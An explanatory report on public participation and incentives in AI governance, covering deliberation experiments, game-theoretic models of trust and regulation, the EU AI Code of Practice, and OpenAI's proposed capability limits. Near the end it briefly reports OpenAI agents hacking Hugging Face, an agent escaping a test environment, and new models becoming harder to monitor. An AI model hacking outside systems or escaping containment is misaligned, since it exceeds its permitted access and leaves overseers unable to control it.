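Leaving out principles that the public disagrees on does not make a model neutral. If a user asks whether vaccination should be compulsory, the model still has to respond, even if only by declining to take a side. Its response will depend on the remaining principles and on training data that the company chose. Public input therefore settles only the questions people already agree on, leaving the company to decide the rest without having to say so.

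The principles that remain also tend to be vague. The public constitution told the model to choose the response with "the most good qualities", and the one that is "most acceptable" or "most worthwhile". An engineer could hardly test for any of these. Other principles can conflict, such as answering questions "without filter" and being least likely to be used for scams. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model and acknowledge that much more human input will be needed.

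They found little polarisation and suggest that public participation in AI could cross partisan divides, though they recognise that people who agree on a principle may still disagree about how to apply it.

Researchers can keep the divisive statements instead. *Habermolt* (2026) describes using Polis to map where people disagree, and another method to select a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. If group A has 800 people and group B has 200, a set of ten might include eight statements that suit group A and two that suit group B. A developer would then know which questions to take back to the public, though it could not simply train one chatbot on contradictory instructions. It could also let users choose where the answer affects only them.

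### People with nothing to lose

Participants in these experiments were mostly members of the public who lost nothing by agreeing. Someone who came to support a higher minimum wage during the citizens' assembly did not have to pay it. The charity money was real, but it did not belong to the people dividing it. Even there, agreement without a facilitator tended to rise less in the groups of participants who said they were more invested in the outcome, though this correlation was weak.

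Experiments in which people speak only for themselves cannot show how representatives of companies or regulators would behave. A company's representative may find a patient's argument convincing but have no authority to accept a rule that would cost her employer millions. A regulator's representative may be bound by a law that discussion cannot change.

Companies would also have more reason to misrepresent their views. The Habermas Machine uses what people write to predict which statements they will accept. If a scribe supplier could accept deleting recordings after 30 days but writes that anything under a year is impossible, the system may draft a statement closer to a year. Rankings stop the supplier from gaining influence by exaggerating the strength of its preferences, but not from lying about what it would accept. Tessler and colleagues say that participants need to contribute in good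 faith, which is easier to expect from paid volunteers than from companies with a commercial interest in the outcome.

Group-aware consensus is designed to protect minorities, but it could also let suppliers block rules meant to constrain them. If suppliers voted similarly enough to form their own group, then at the cut-off Huang and colleagues used, just over a quarter of them could block a rule that everyone else supported.

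A better test would ask groups of suppliers, regulators, doctors and patients to decide how long an AI scribe may keep recordings, with the suppliers' profits depending on the result. Only some groups would go through a mediated discussion first. The researchers would compare what the groups agreed, then check a year later whether the suppliers had deleted the recordings.

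## What game theory says about when agreement leads to cooperation

Participants in experiments on discussion mostly had nothing to lose by agreeing. Game theorists can model situations where people do have something to lose. They write down what each party gains or loses under every combination of choices, then work out which choices would last if everyone followed their own interests.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models the choices of three groups. Users either trust an AI system and adopt it, or don't use it. Developers either comply with safety rules or ignore them. Regulators either enforce the rules or avoid the cost of enforcement. Regulators in this model can be as self-interested as the other two groups, for example because a government has handed regulation to private audit firms.

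Alalawi and colleagues used evolutionary game theory, which does not assume that people are fully rational or well informed. In their model, people copy others in their own group who are doing better, so a choice spreads as long as it has a higher payoff than the alternative. Let x be the share of users who trust, y the share of developers who comply and z the share of regulators who enforce.

### Why enforcement disappears

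Each encounter involves one user, one developer and one regulator. The numbers in the table are illustrative and were not estimated from real companies. Most match values that Alalawi and colleagues used in simulations, but the worked example is not theirs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| b_U | A user's benefit from adopting a safe system | 4 |
| ε | The fraction of that benefit the user gets if the system is unsafe (a negative number means harm) | −0.5 |
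| b_P | A developer's income when a user adopts | 4 |
| c_P | The extra cost of complying | 0.5 |
| u | The penalty for a developer caught breaking the rules | 1.5 |
| b_R | A regulator's income when a user adopts, for example from a tax on sales | 4 |
| c_R | The cost of enforcing | 0.5 |
| v | The cost to the regulator of punishing a developer | 0.5 |
| b_fo | A reward for the regulator for catching an unsafe developer | 0 |

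A user who trusts gets b_U from a developer who complies and ε·b_U from one who does not, while a user who stays away gets nothing. The average gain from trusting is therefore b_U(y + ε(1 − y)).

Complying always costs a developer c_P. It avoids the penalty u only when the user adopts and the regulator enforces, which happens in a share x·z of encounters. The average gain from complying is therefore u·x·z − c_P.

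Enforcing always costs a regulator c_R, plus v whenever a user has adopted an unsafe system. The regulator's income depends only on whether the user adopts, so enforcing does not change it. The gain from enforcing is therefore −c_R − v·x(1 − y), which is negative whatever anyone else does.

Suppose that at first all users trust AI systems, all developers comply with the rules and all regulators enforce them. A regulator that stops enforcing gains 0.5 in payoff and loses nothing, because users cannot tell it from the others. Other regulators copy it. Once fewer than a third of regulators enforce, developers do better by ignoring the rules, and once fewer than a third of developers comply, users do better by not using the systems. Cooperation breaks down even though all three groups preferred the situation they started in.

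If an unsafe system were still slightly useful (ε > 0), users would keep adopting it, so trust would persist even though the system was unsafe.

A larger penalty only delays the collapse. If the penalty u were 15 instead of 1.5, developers would keep complying until fewer than one in thirty regulators enforced, but enforcement would still fall below that level.

### Paying regulators for each catch

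One remedy is for the government to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. The gain from enforcing then becomes −c_R + (b_fo − v)·x(1 − y), which can be positive. But regulators can earn the reward only when some developers are unsafe.

Suppose the reward for catching a non-compliant developer is 2 and everyone trusts. Punishing the developer takes 0.5 off the regulator's payoff, leaving 1.5. Regulators gain from enforcing only while fewer than two-thirds of developers comply, and developers gain from complying only while more than a third of regulators enforce. Regulators therefore enforce less when enough developers comply, developers then comply less, and regulators start enforcing again. Alalawi and colleagues found such cycles in two of six simulations with different starting shares and risks, while trust never became established in three others.

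The paper also lists universal trust and compliance without enforcement as a stable outcome in one case. This seems to be a mistake, because the paper's formula implies that a developer in that situation would save c_P by breaking the rules.

### Users who look at the regulator's record

The other remedy is to let users see regulators' records. Some users then adopt a system only if its regulator enforces the rules, and x becomes the share of users who behave this way. The rest never adopt. The gains are now:

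- for users, from trusting conditionally: b_U·z(y + ε(1 − y))
- for developers, from complying: −c_P + u·x·z
- for regulators, from enforcing: −c_R + b_R·x + (b_fo − v)·x(1 − y)

The term b_R·x is the important change because a regulator that stops enforcing now loses its income from every user who looks at its record. The table shows the gains in the example when all three shares start at the same level.

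| Starting share in each group | Users | Developers | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.06 | 0.72 | 3.06 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.13 | 1.38 |
| 10% | −0.14 | −0.49 | −0.15 |

For instance, the developers' gain at 90% is −0.5 + 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.72. Trust, compliance and enforcement all spread if they start at 90% and all shrink if they start at 10%, although the payoffs and people's preferences are the same in both cases. This makes it a coordination problem, like that of the two developers who would each run safety tests if they expected the other to.

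When compliance starts at 50%, developers at first do slightly better by ignoring the rules, so compliance dips to about 49%. It then recovers because trust and enforcement are growing, and complying becomes the better choice as soon as x·z passes one-third. One reluctant group therefore does not always prevent cooperation, if the other two move quickly enough.

Full cooperation can sustain itself only if the penalty exceeds the cost of complying (u > c_P) and the regulator's income from adoption exceeds the cost of enforcing (b_R > c_R). When Alalawi and colleagues raised c_R from 0.5 to 5, conditional trust no longer produced safe development. If unsafe AI was still mildly useful, conditional trust even reduced adoption, because users avoided systems that no regulator had properly checked. The journal version, *Trust AI Regulation?* (2026), keeps the condition that regulation must not cost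 too much.

The starting point matters less in their simulations of small populations, where each group has 100 members who occasionally switch strategies at random. When enforcement was cheap, conditional trust led to full cooperation in the long run, whether or not unsafe AI harmed users. While no regulator enforces, users who check records never adopt AI, so they do no worse than users who always stay away, and their number can grow by chance. In the example, once about one user in seven checks records, a regulator gains by enforcing. But cooperation may take far longer to emerge this way than a government can wait.

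### What consultation could change

Neither consultation nor discussion appears in the model, so its bearing on them is a matter of inference.

Consultation could make expectations known. Suppose hospitals would buy an AI scribe only if its regulator had a good record, but the regulator assumes they look only at the price. The regulator would then see little reason to spend money on enforcement. If enough hospitals stated their condition publicly, the regulator could expect to lose income by doing nothing, and developers could expect inspections. The statements could move the system from the third row of the table towards the first without any change in the hospitals' values.

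A consultation could also make regulators' records known. Users can't act on a record they can't see, and the consultation could establish what patients and doctors need to know about an inspection to judge it. Someone would still have to publish the records and keep them accurate.

Consultation could not remove the cost of complying. If complying cost a developer 2 instead of 0.5, its gain would be −2 + 1.5·x·z, which is negative even if everyone else cooperates. The problem would then be an incentive conflict, which reassurance would not resolve. Stakeholders might suggest a cheaper way to meet the rules, which an engineer would have to build, or support a larger penalty, which a legislature would have to pass.

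Values can be part of the payoffs. Suppose the developer's managers would accept a loss of 0.2 to avoid releasing an unsafe system. The effective cost of complying then falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and complying becomes the better choice once x·z passes 0.2 instead of 0.33. If they would accept a loss of more than 0.5, they would comply without any regulator. A consultation that made them willing to accept that large a loss would change behaviour on its own, but one that only led them to endorse safety in a statement would not.

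Honest consultation could also do harm. If it revealed that few users would ever refuse a product, regulators and developers would learn that they could do less without driving users away. Researchers therefore need to ask users both whether they want a system to be safe and whether they would stop using it if its regulator had failed to inspect it.

### Reporters as watchdogs

Users rarely study a regulator's record themselves, so two models from 2025 add journalists and other commentators. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), commentators have their own interests. They can pay c_I to investigate and give accurate advice, or save the money and be wrong with probability p_w. A correct recommendation earns them b_I in reputation, and a wrong one reduces their payoff by c_w. If all users follow their advice, the expected gain from investigating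 is p_w(b_I + c_w) − c_I.

If an uninvestigated recommendation is wrong half the time, and b_I and c_w are both 1, investigating is worth 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1 before costs. Balabanova and colleagues tried investigation costs of 0.5 and 5, so investigating is worthwhile only at the lower cost.

When commentators investigate regulators, full cooperation is stable if investigating is worthwhile for them and the earlier conditions, u > c_P and b_R > c_R, hold. If unsafe AI harms users, universal non-cooperation is also stable. Better information therefore does not remove the coordination problem, because the outcome still depends on the starting point.

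When commentators investigate developers directly, developers may comply without any regulator, because an unsafe developer loses the sale, worth 4 in the example, instead of risking a penalty of 1.5. In this version, regulators mostly stop enforcing because accurate reporting makes enforcement unnecessary, which is fine only while the reporting stays accurate.

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) leave the regulator out of their model in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* Users can always adopt, never adopt, pay for reporting that is right with probability q, or follow free reporting that is no better than a coin flip. Cooperation fails if q is too low, or if the paid reporting or safety costs too much.

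Their payoffs determine how accurate the reporting has to be. If every user pays for reporting that is right a share q of the time, a safe developer sells to a share q of users and an unsafe one to a share 1 − q. With income of 4 per sale and a safety cost of 0.5, safe development is more profitable when 4q − 0.5 > 4(1 − q), so reporting has to be right more than 56% of the time. If safety costs 2, the threshold rises to 75%.

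But if all developers are safe, a user who adopts everything does better than one who pays for news. Users then stop paying, and developers have less to fear. In practice, reporting can still change a company's conduct. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues cite a Vox investigation into contracts that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company. OpenAI dropped the clauses afterwards, though a company gives up much less by dropping a contract clause than by dropping a profitable product.

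### When trusting means checking less

Most people use an AI system many times and can change their minds about it. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore models repeated encounters between a user and a developer, and defines trust as checking less often. A user might check by verifying a language model's answer or finding out how regulators audited the system.

In the model, users can always adopt, never adopt, or adopt once and then continue only if the developer was safe in the previous round. This third strategy requires a check every round, and each check lowers the user's payoff. Two other strategies check less often. One switches to occasional checks after a run of safe results, and the other stops adopting after a run of unsafe ones but still checks occasionally. In the main simulations, a user who switches after three safe rounds checks a quarter of the time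 from then on. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, that user makes 4.75 checks on average instead of 10.

Even a few users who check whether AI is safe can make safety more profitable for a developer. In one of the simulations, a sale brings in 4, safety costs 0.5 and the penalty for unsafe AI is only 0.1. Over ten rounds, a safe developer earns an average of 3.5 per round. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 from a user who never checks, but only 0.39 from one who checks and leaves after the first round. If everyone is willing to adopt at first, the safe developer earns more once just over 11% of users check.

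Everyone benefits when some users check the developer's behavior, but only those who check bear the cost. When the developer is safe, a user who never checks gets a payoff of 4, while one who always checks gets 4 minus the cost of checking. Users who check therefore have a reason to stop, and the more they trust the system, the easier it becomes for the developer to abuse that trust.

Bashir and colleagues found three simple outcomes that can last:

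| Outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Developers are unsafe and nobody adopts | Unsafe AI harms users |
| Developers are unsafe and everyone adopts | Unsafe AI still benefits users, and the penalty is below the cost of safety |
| Developers are safe and everyone adopts | The penalty exceeds the cost of safety |

With a low checking cost, developers became safe even though the penalty was too low to make that outcome stable. Safety may have been declining too slowly for the decline to show before the simulation ended. With a checking cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. With a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers took advantage, and most users ended up not adopting.

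Doctors who use AI scribes face this choice. NHS England tells them to check every note, but they adopted the scribe to save time. A doctor who has seen fifty accurate notes has good reason to skim the next one. Checking would take less time if the display marked the drug names and diagnoses in each note so that the doctor could compare them with the recording. Doctors could tell developers this in a consultation, and acting on it would change the payoffs.

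### Language models as players

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, used Alalawi and colleagues' payoffs but had language models play the game instead of calculating which strategies would spread. Three copies of either GPT-4o or Mistral Large played the user, the developer and the regulator.

In single encounters, the two models reacted to conditional trust in opposite ways. Copies of GPT-4o mostly did not trust when users could not see the regulator's record, but became more trusting and compliant when users could see it. Copies of Mistral Large often cooperated fully when the record was hidden, but settled on no trust, no compliance and no enforcement when it was visible, even if enforcing reduced the regulator's payoff only slightly.

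Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and became less so. Cooperation among the players run by Mistral dipped and then recovered. When Buscemi and colleagues gave one player at a time a personality, for example by making the regulator strict or the user risk-averse, the games mostly ended in mutual non-cooperation with both models.

Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models combined the payoffs with attitudes to regulation from their training data. If changing the model can reverse the result, the test is poor evidence about how people would behave. Both models are also much less capable than today's.

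The wording of the instructions may matter too. Balabanova and colleagues ran a similar test and published the instructions they gave the models. These described each player's two possible actions, then listed the payoffs for "Option A" and "Option B" without saying which action was which. For three of the four players, the action described first was actually Option B. A model in one of those roles that assumed the order was the same would have matched the payoffs to the wrong actions.

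The players in both tests could not talk to each other because the researchers left the software's communication setting off. Running the same games with it on would be an easy first test of whether discussion changes anything, though people might again behave differently.

### Cooperation between developers

In the model by Alalawi and colleagues, a developer's earnings do not depend on what other developers do. They acknowledge that the model does not fully capture the race between AI companies. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, addressed that race directly in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019).

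A company cooperates, in their terms, if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, which can include delaying a release. Let p be the probability it assigns to its rival cooperating. It gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. Cooperating is then worthwhile when:

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

Five changes make this more likely.

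| Factor | Change | Possible means |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Let outsiders see how the company develops its systems |
| Shared upside | a rises | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | b rises | Joint research makes safety work cheaper |
| Low advantage | c falls | Courts hold companies liable for harm |
| Shared downside | d falls | Customers pay less when every product is unsafe |

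In the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to test, each would test only if it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. If the payoff for testing alone rose from 1 to 1.5, a probability above one-third would be enough. Developers therefore need less trust in each other when they lose less by testing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by not testing even if it is certain that its rival will test.

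Askell and colleagues note that every change to the payoffs or probabilities that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, but not the other way round. A government that does not know which problem companies face is therefore safer changing the payoffs than relying on reassurance.

Consultation can help most with p. Askell and colleagues argue that *common knowledge* of a shared concern can be critical for starting cooperation. Each company then knows that the other shares the concern, and knows that the other knows this too. Confidential interviews with each company could reveal the same concern without giving either a reason to change its plans. A public statement can do more if the rival has reason to believe it.

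Working out precise design requirements can help companies cooperate as well as help engineers build the product. Askell and colleagues warn that if an agreement is vague, it may be unclear what counts as breaking it. A rival can check a promise to publish the results of a named test before release much more easily than a promise to "test responsibly."

Cooperation is usually easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because they can reward good behaviour and retaliate against bad. Askell and colleagues point out that this incentive weakens if AI progress is so rapid that the race is more like a single encounter. Cooperation is also harder when the leading companies are nearly level, since each could gain the lead by cutting corners.

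Their argument assumes that being first is at least moderately valuable. They accept that this may be wrong, since companies that enter a market later can learn from the pioneers and often do better. They also treat cooperation as a yes-or-no choice, whereas a company can spend a little more or less on safety, or neglect it without meaning to.

Experience in other industries suggests that agreements between companies work better when a regulator backs them. Askell and colleagues compare the US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and is generally considered more successful. They suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor the institute's programme and impose real sanctions.

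Cooperation between companies can harm others. Companies that agree to fix prices solve a collective problem at their customers' expense. A safety agreement could likewise serve companies and not the public if they set the standard at whatever level they already met, which is a good reason to consult users and other affected people about the standard.

### Changing the assumptions

Some of these models' simplifications determine their results. In the model by Alalawi and colleagues, users can influence regulators only because regulators earn more when more people adopt AI, but a public regulator with a fixed budget does not. If b_R is zero and there is no reward for catching developers, enforcing always loses money, even when users can see the record, and enforcement disappears again. A government could restore the incentive by tying the budget to performance, but a regulator that earns money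 from adoption also has a reason to look stricter than it is.

The example also assumes that an enforcing regulator catches every developer who breaks the rules. If it catches half of them, the expected penalty falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and complying is the better choice only when x·z exceeds two-thirds. If it catches fewer than a third, complying is never the better choice.

Competition can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer that skips safety work reaches the market earlier and earns an extra 1.2. The full cost of complying is then 1.7, more than the penalty of 1.5. This turns the coordination problem into an incentive conflict, even though nobody's values have changed.

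Treating each group as uniform hides differences among its members. A large company may easily comply with a rule that a start-up can't afford to follow, so the average cost of compliance doesn't reliably show whether both will comply. Hospitals can study a regulator's record and refuse to buy, while a patient may not know which AI scribe their doctor uses. A consultation that combined hospitals and patients as "users" could overestimate how many would act on a bad record.

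Imitation is also more plausible for some groups than others. Users may copy their colleagues and audit firms their competitors, but England's single medicines regulator has no domestic peer to copy, and its staff follow laws and ministers as well as incentives. Bashir and colleagues instead had simulated users and developers learn from their own experience. Cooperation generally survived higher checking costs than it had with imitation, but still declined as those costs rose. With fast learning and little experimentation, all developers were unsafe once a check cost 1, whereas with slower learning and more experimentation, 56% were still safe at a cost of 2. The finding that cooperation declines as checking costs rise is therefore more reliable than any particular threshold.

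The largest uncertainty is in the payoffs, which the researchers chose. Economists could estimate what compliance costs a developer and how a regulator's income depends on adoption. It would be harder to estimate how many users would give up a useful product because its regulator had a poor record, since people can say in a survey that they would without having to do it.

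## What negotiations between companies, governments and the public have produced

Parties to a real negotiation have their own payoffs, unlike the players in a game-theoretic model, whose payoffs the theorist has to choose. A company that accepts a rule may have to spend money on it, so the record of who wrote a text, who objected and who signed can show whether the parties still agree when agreeing costs them money.

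### Who wrote the EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts legal obligations on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the Act is rather vague about how to meet these obligations, so the EU wanted a code of practice to supply the details. Providers of models trained with more than 10²³ calculations must document them and have a copyright policy. The Act treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a systemic risk, and their providers must also meet stricter safety requirements.

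The European Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to write the code. It reported that nearly 1,000 people from AI companies, other industries, universities and civil society attended the opening online meeting on 30 September 2024. The experts then chaired four groups, whose participants could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks. The chairs had to combine these comments into a draft. On Arnstein's ladder this is consultation, because the participants could not settle or block anything in the text.

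AI companies also got their own workshops with the chairs because, the European Commission said, they were the code's "main addressees". The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Everyone else received high-level minutes, so a writers' association could learn that companies disliked a measure, but not which companies.

### What changed between the drafts

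The experts published their first draft on 14 November 2024 and their second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). With only five weeks between drafts, they mostly clarified the wording, added detail and refined their approach to proportionality. A third draft followed in March 2025. The final code came out on 10 July, three weeks before the legal obligations took effect, as Andrews noted in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

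Companies complained about the burden of the code. Meta wrote in a confidential lobby paper that the second draft was "regulatory overreach" and threatened AI innovation in the EU. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* made the paper public. The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, concluded from interviews and lobby papers that tech companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had "weakened the rules around advanced AI", as Euronews (2025) reported. The companies included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. The European Writers' Council, one of the participants, also said in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) that the procedure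 was flawed and favoured the industry.

In June 2025 the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, alleging that consultancies helping the Commission draft the code had conflicts of interest (*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, Kroet, 2025). Later that month, Nemitz and Oueslati objected in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission was giving a few leading US companies privileged access just as drafting was about to finish.

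The second draft would have required providers of the most advanced models to always assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft made this a risk for them to consider, and the final code left it off its short list of compulsory risks. This weakening was a loss for the people who had asked for the requirement. It is consistent with the campaigners' account but does not prove it, since the experts may have independently chosen to focus on dangers specific to the most capable models.

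The companies would have had leverage even without their extra workshops. Signing is voluntary, and a code that no large developer signed would have been an embarrassment. Any of them could threaten not to sign, and the writers had nothing to withhold in return. The companies know which tests are feasible and how much they cost, which is a decent reason to hear them at length but a weaker reason to hear them under different rules from everyone else.

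### Who signed and why

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. The page does not list Meta or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba as signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

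A company that refuses the code must still obey the law. The European Commission expects xAI to show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, and the Commission has said it will focus on checking whether they follow the code.

A company can therefore sign the code without caring about any of its values. Suppose that following the code would cost a developer €4 million and proving compliance another way would cost €6 million. These invented figures illustrate what the law and the consultation could each contribute.

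| Situation | Cost of signing | Cost of not signing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Act applies | €4m | €6m | Sign |
| There is no Act | €4m | €0 | Don't sign |
| The Act applies, and the experts add €3m of work to the code | €7m | €6m | Don't sign |
| As above, but the developer shows them how to do all the work for €2m less | €5m | €6m | Sign |

Under the Act, this developer saves money by signing. Without it, the developer would sign only if protecting its reputation or satisfying its managers' consciences were worth more than €4 million. In the last row, the experts learn through consultation of a cheaper way to get the same protection. But they could also have cut the cost by €2 million by removing some of the work the code requires. The company would sign in either case, so a long list of signatories doesn't show whether consultation improved the code or weakened it.

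The law also does not fully explain which companies signed. Google and Meta both provide large models in Europe, faced the same Act and had access to the same workshops, yet only Google signed. xAI evidently found the safety chapter acceptable but not the other two. Each company's opinion of the text, or of being seen to accept it, must have made some difference.

### The code since August 2026

The code had little force in its first year because the Commission could not yet fine providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Two days before that date, Daws (2026) described in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* how OpenAI had matched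 its practices to the code. OpenAI had signed the code long before, so the coming enforcement is a more likely reason for the timing than a change in the company's values.

In the conditional-trust model, cooperation lasts only if the penalty exceeds the cost of complying, and the maximum fine here easily does. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million. If complying costs €6 million, ignoring the rules pays only when the chance of the full fine is below 2%. A fine of €30 million would raise that threshold to 20%, so the likelihood of getting caught would matter much more. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

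The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026), a lawyer whose firm represents such providers says the office expected them to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If Mätzler is right, the voluntary code has become the standard even for companies that refused to sign it. That would make the dispute over who influenced the drafts more important than it seemed in 2025.

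The Commission is also preparing for long cases. Under an October draft, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period in which it can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the whole code, but both still had safety incidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reports that by November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without the code, but the companies now have to answer a regulator's questions about them.

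Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers identify a bigger weakness, which is that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. The letter urges the EU to build the capacity to check claims about matters such as computing power and test results, and to use its full range of sanctions. The two developers deciding whether to run safety tests had the same problem with unverified promises.

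### The citizens' track at the United Nations

Ordinary citizens had hardly any part in the EU negotiation, where civil society organisations spoke for them. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants the United Nations to involve citizens directly. The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025 as a forum for governments and other stakeholders, and it first met in Geneva in July 2026.

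The campaign aims to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly. In Geneva, where citizens had no established track of their own, the campaigners launched a white paper and held events. On 31 July they published recommendations for the next Dialogue, asking for practical steps to support such a track. In September they began to build part of it themselves, holding workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for communities that want to run an assembly on AI.

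The toolkit might help people reach a considered view, which the surveys in OpenAI's project gave them little time to do, but it cannot make anyone act on that view. The Dialogue cannot bind companies or governments, so a citizens' track within it would be only advisory. The campaign could still matter if governments took citizens' recommendations home and had to reply to them publicly, as the UK government had to reply to the Lords committee. So far the record mostly covers what the campaigners asked for and did, which is evidence of demand for a public role but not of the public's influence.

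Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026), published in December, helps explain why governments are slow to offer one. Judith Townend interviewed eight British civil servants and practitioners who had worked on public participation, and had them begin by completing a hypothetical story so that they could speak more freely. Most described a culture of risk aversion, in which colleagues feared exposing their work to the public and the press. Officials can avoid that exposure by not consulting anyone. The interviewees also said that senior leaders have to set aside budget and time for consultation. Eight people cannot represent the whole civil service, and Connected by Data has an interest in the subject because it is the interim secretariat of the citizens' track.

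### A formal seat for affected people

Anna Lenhart's *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes bringing affected people into existing government decision-making. Lenhart focuses on systems that help decide who gets a job, a housing voucher or bail, and calls the people these systems assess "decision subjects".

Her model is a programme at the US Food and Drug Administration. During the AIDS epidemic, patients demanded a say in drug development, and officials came to see the value of their experience. The agency now recruits and trains patients and involves them in its oversight of the industry, including decisions about how to design trials, what to measure, how to weigh risks against benefits and what labels should say.

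Lenhart suggests two pilots to involve decision subjects, the people an AI system makes decisions about. The General Services Administration, which does much of the federal government's buying, would include them when it procures such a system, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would involve them in shaping standards. Congress could add a similar programme to new AI laws.

One of her reasons is that somebody has to choose between definitions of fairness, as Amsterdam's officials did for the city's welfare model. A representative at the procurement stage could have argued about the definition before the city had spent two years on the project, and could also have asked whether the city needed the model at all. That question is harder to ask once the model exists.

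The comparison with medicines has limits. Patients and drug companies both want a drug that works, and a patient representative can often speak for people with the same disease. But someone refused bail may have little in common with someone refused a housing voucher, or even with another defendant, and may want no algorithm rather than a better one. Lenhart acknowledges the danger of participation-washing, and says the drug agency's programme has struggled with accessibility and exploitation. A seat also doesn't let representatives block a plan. If the agency can outvote or ignore them, they are in much the same position as Amsterdam's Participation Council, though they would hear about the plan earlier.

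The EU has given some outsiders a formal advisory role. In November 2026 the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe to represent non-commercial views and one from an analytics company to represent commercial views. Uuk reports that the AI Office briefed the Forum on its enforcement work. Companies that signed the code have a separate Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which works on applying the code consistently. The Forum's civil society members can advise on the rules in general, while the signatories help work out what the code means in practice, and those details determine much of how norms become design requirements.

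### OpenAI and Anthropic on limits

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, started a discussion between two rival developers about limits on their own products. He proposed that AI companies adopt common limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He suggested perplexity as a yardstick, along with other measurements.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. After its first stage of training, a model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 by the time its models began to solve open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's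 *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2.1 means a model is as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.1 equally likely fragments.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and thought every leading developer should be willing to commit to that.

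They also argued that the rules have to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. In September, after one of its agents had escaped from a test environment, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models, which it says put it at a disadvantage to its rivals. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the post leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the education writer Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is fair about the post, which contains no condition precise enough to stop anyone, but too harsh on the principle, because a limit that moves can still stop a company until it meets a condition.

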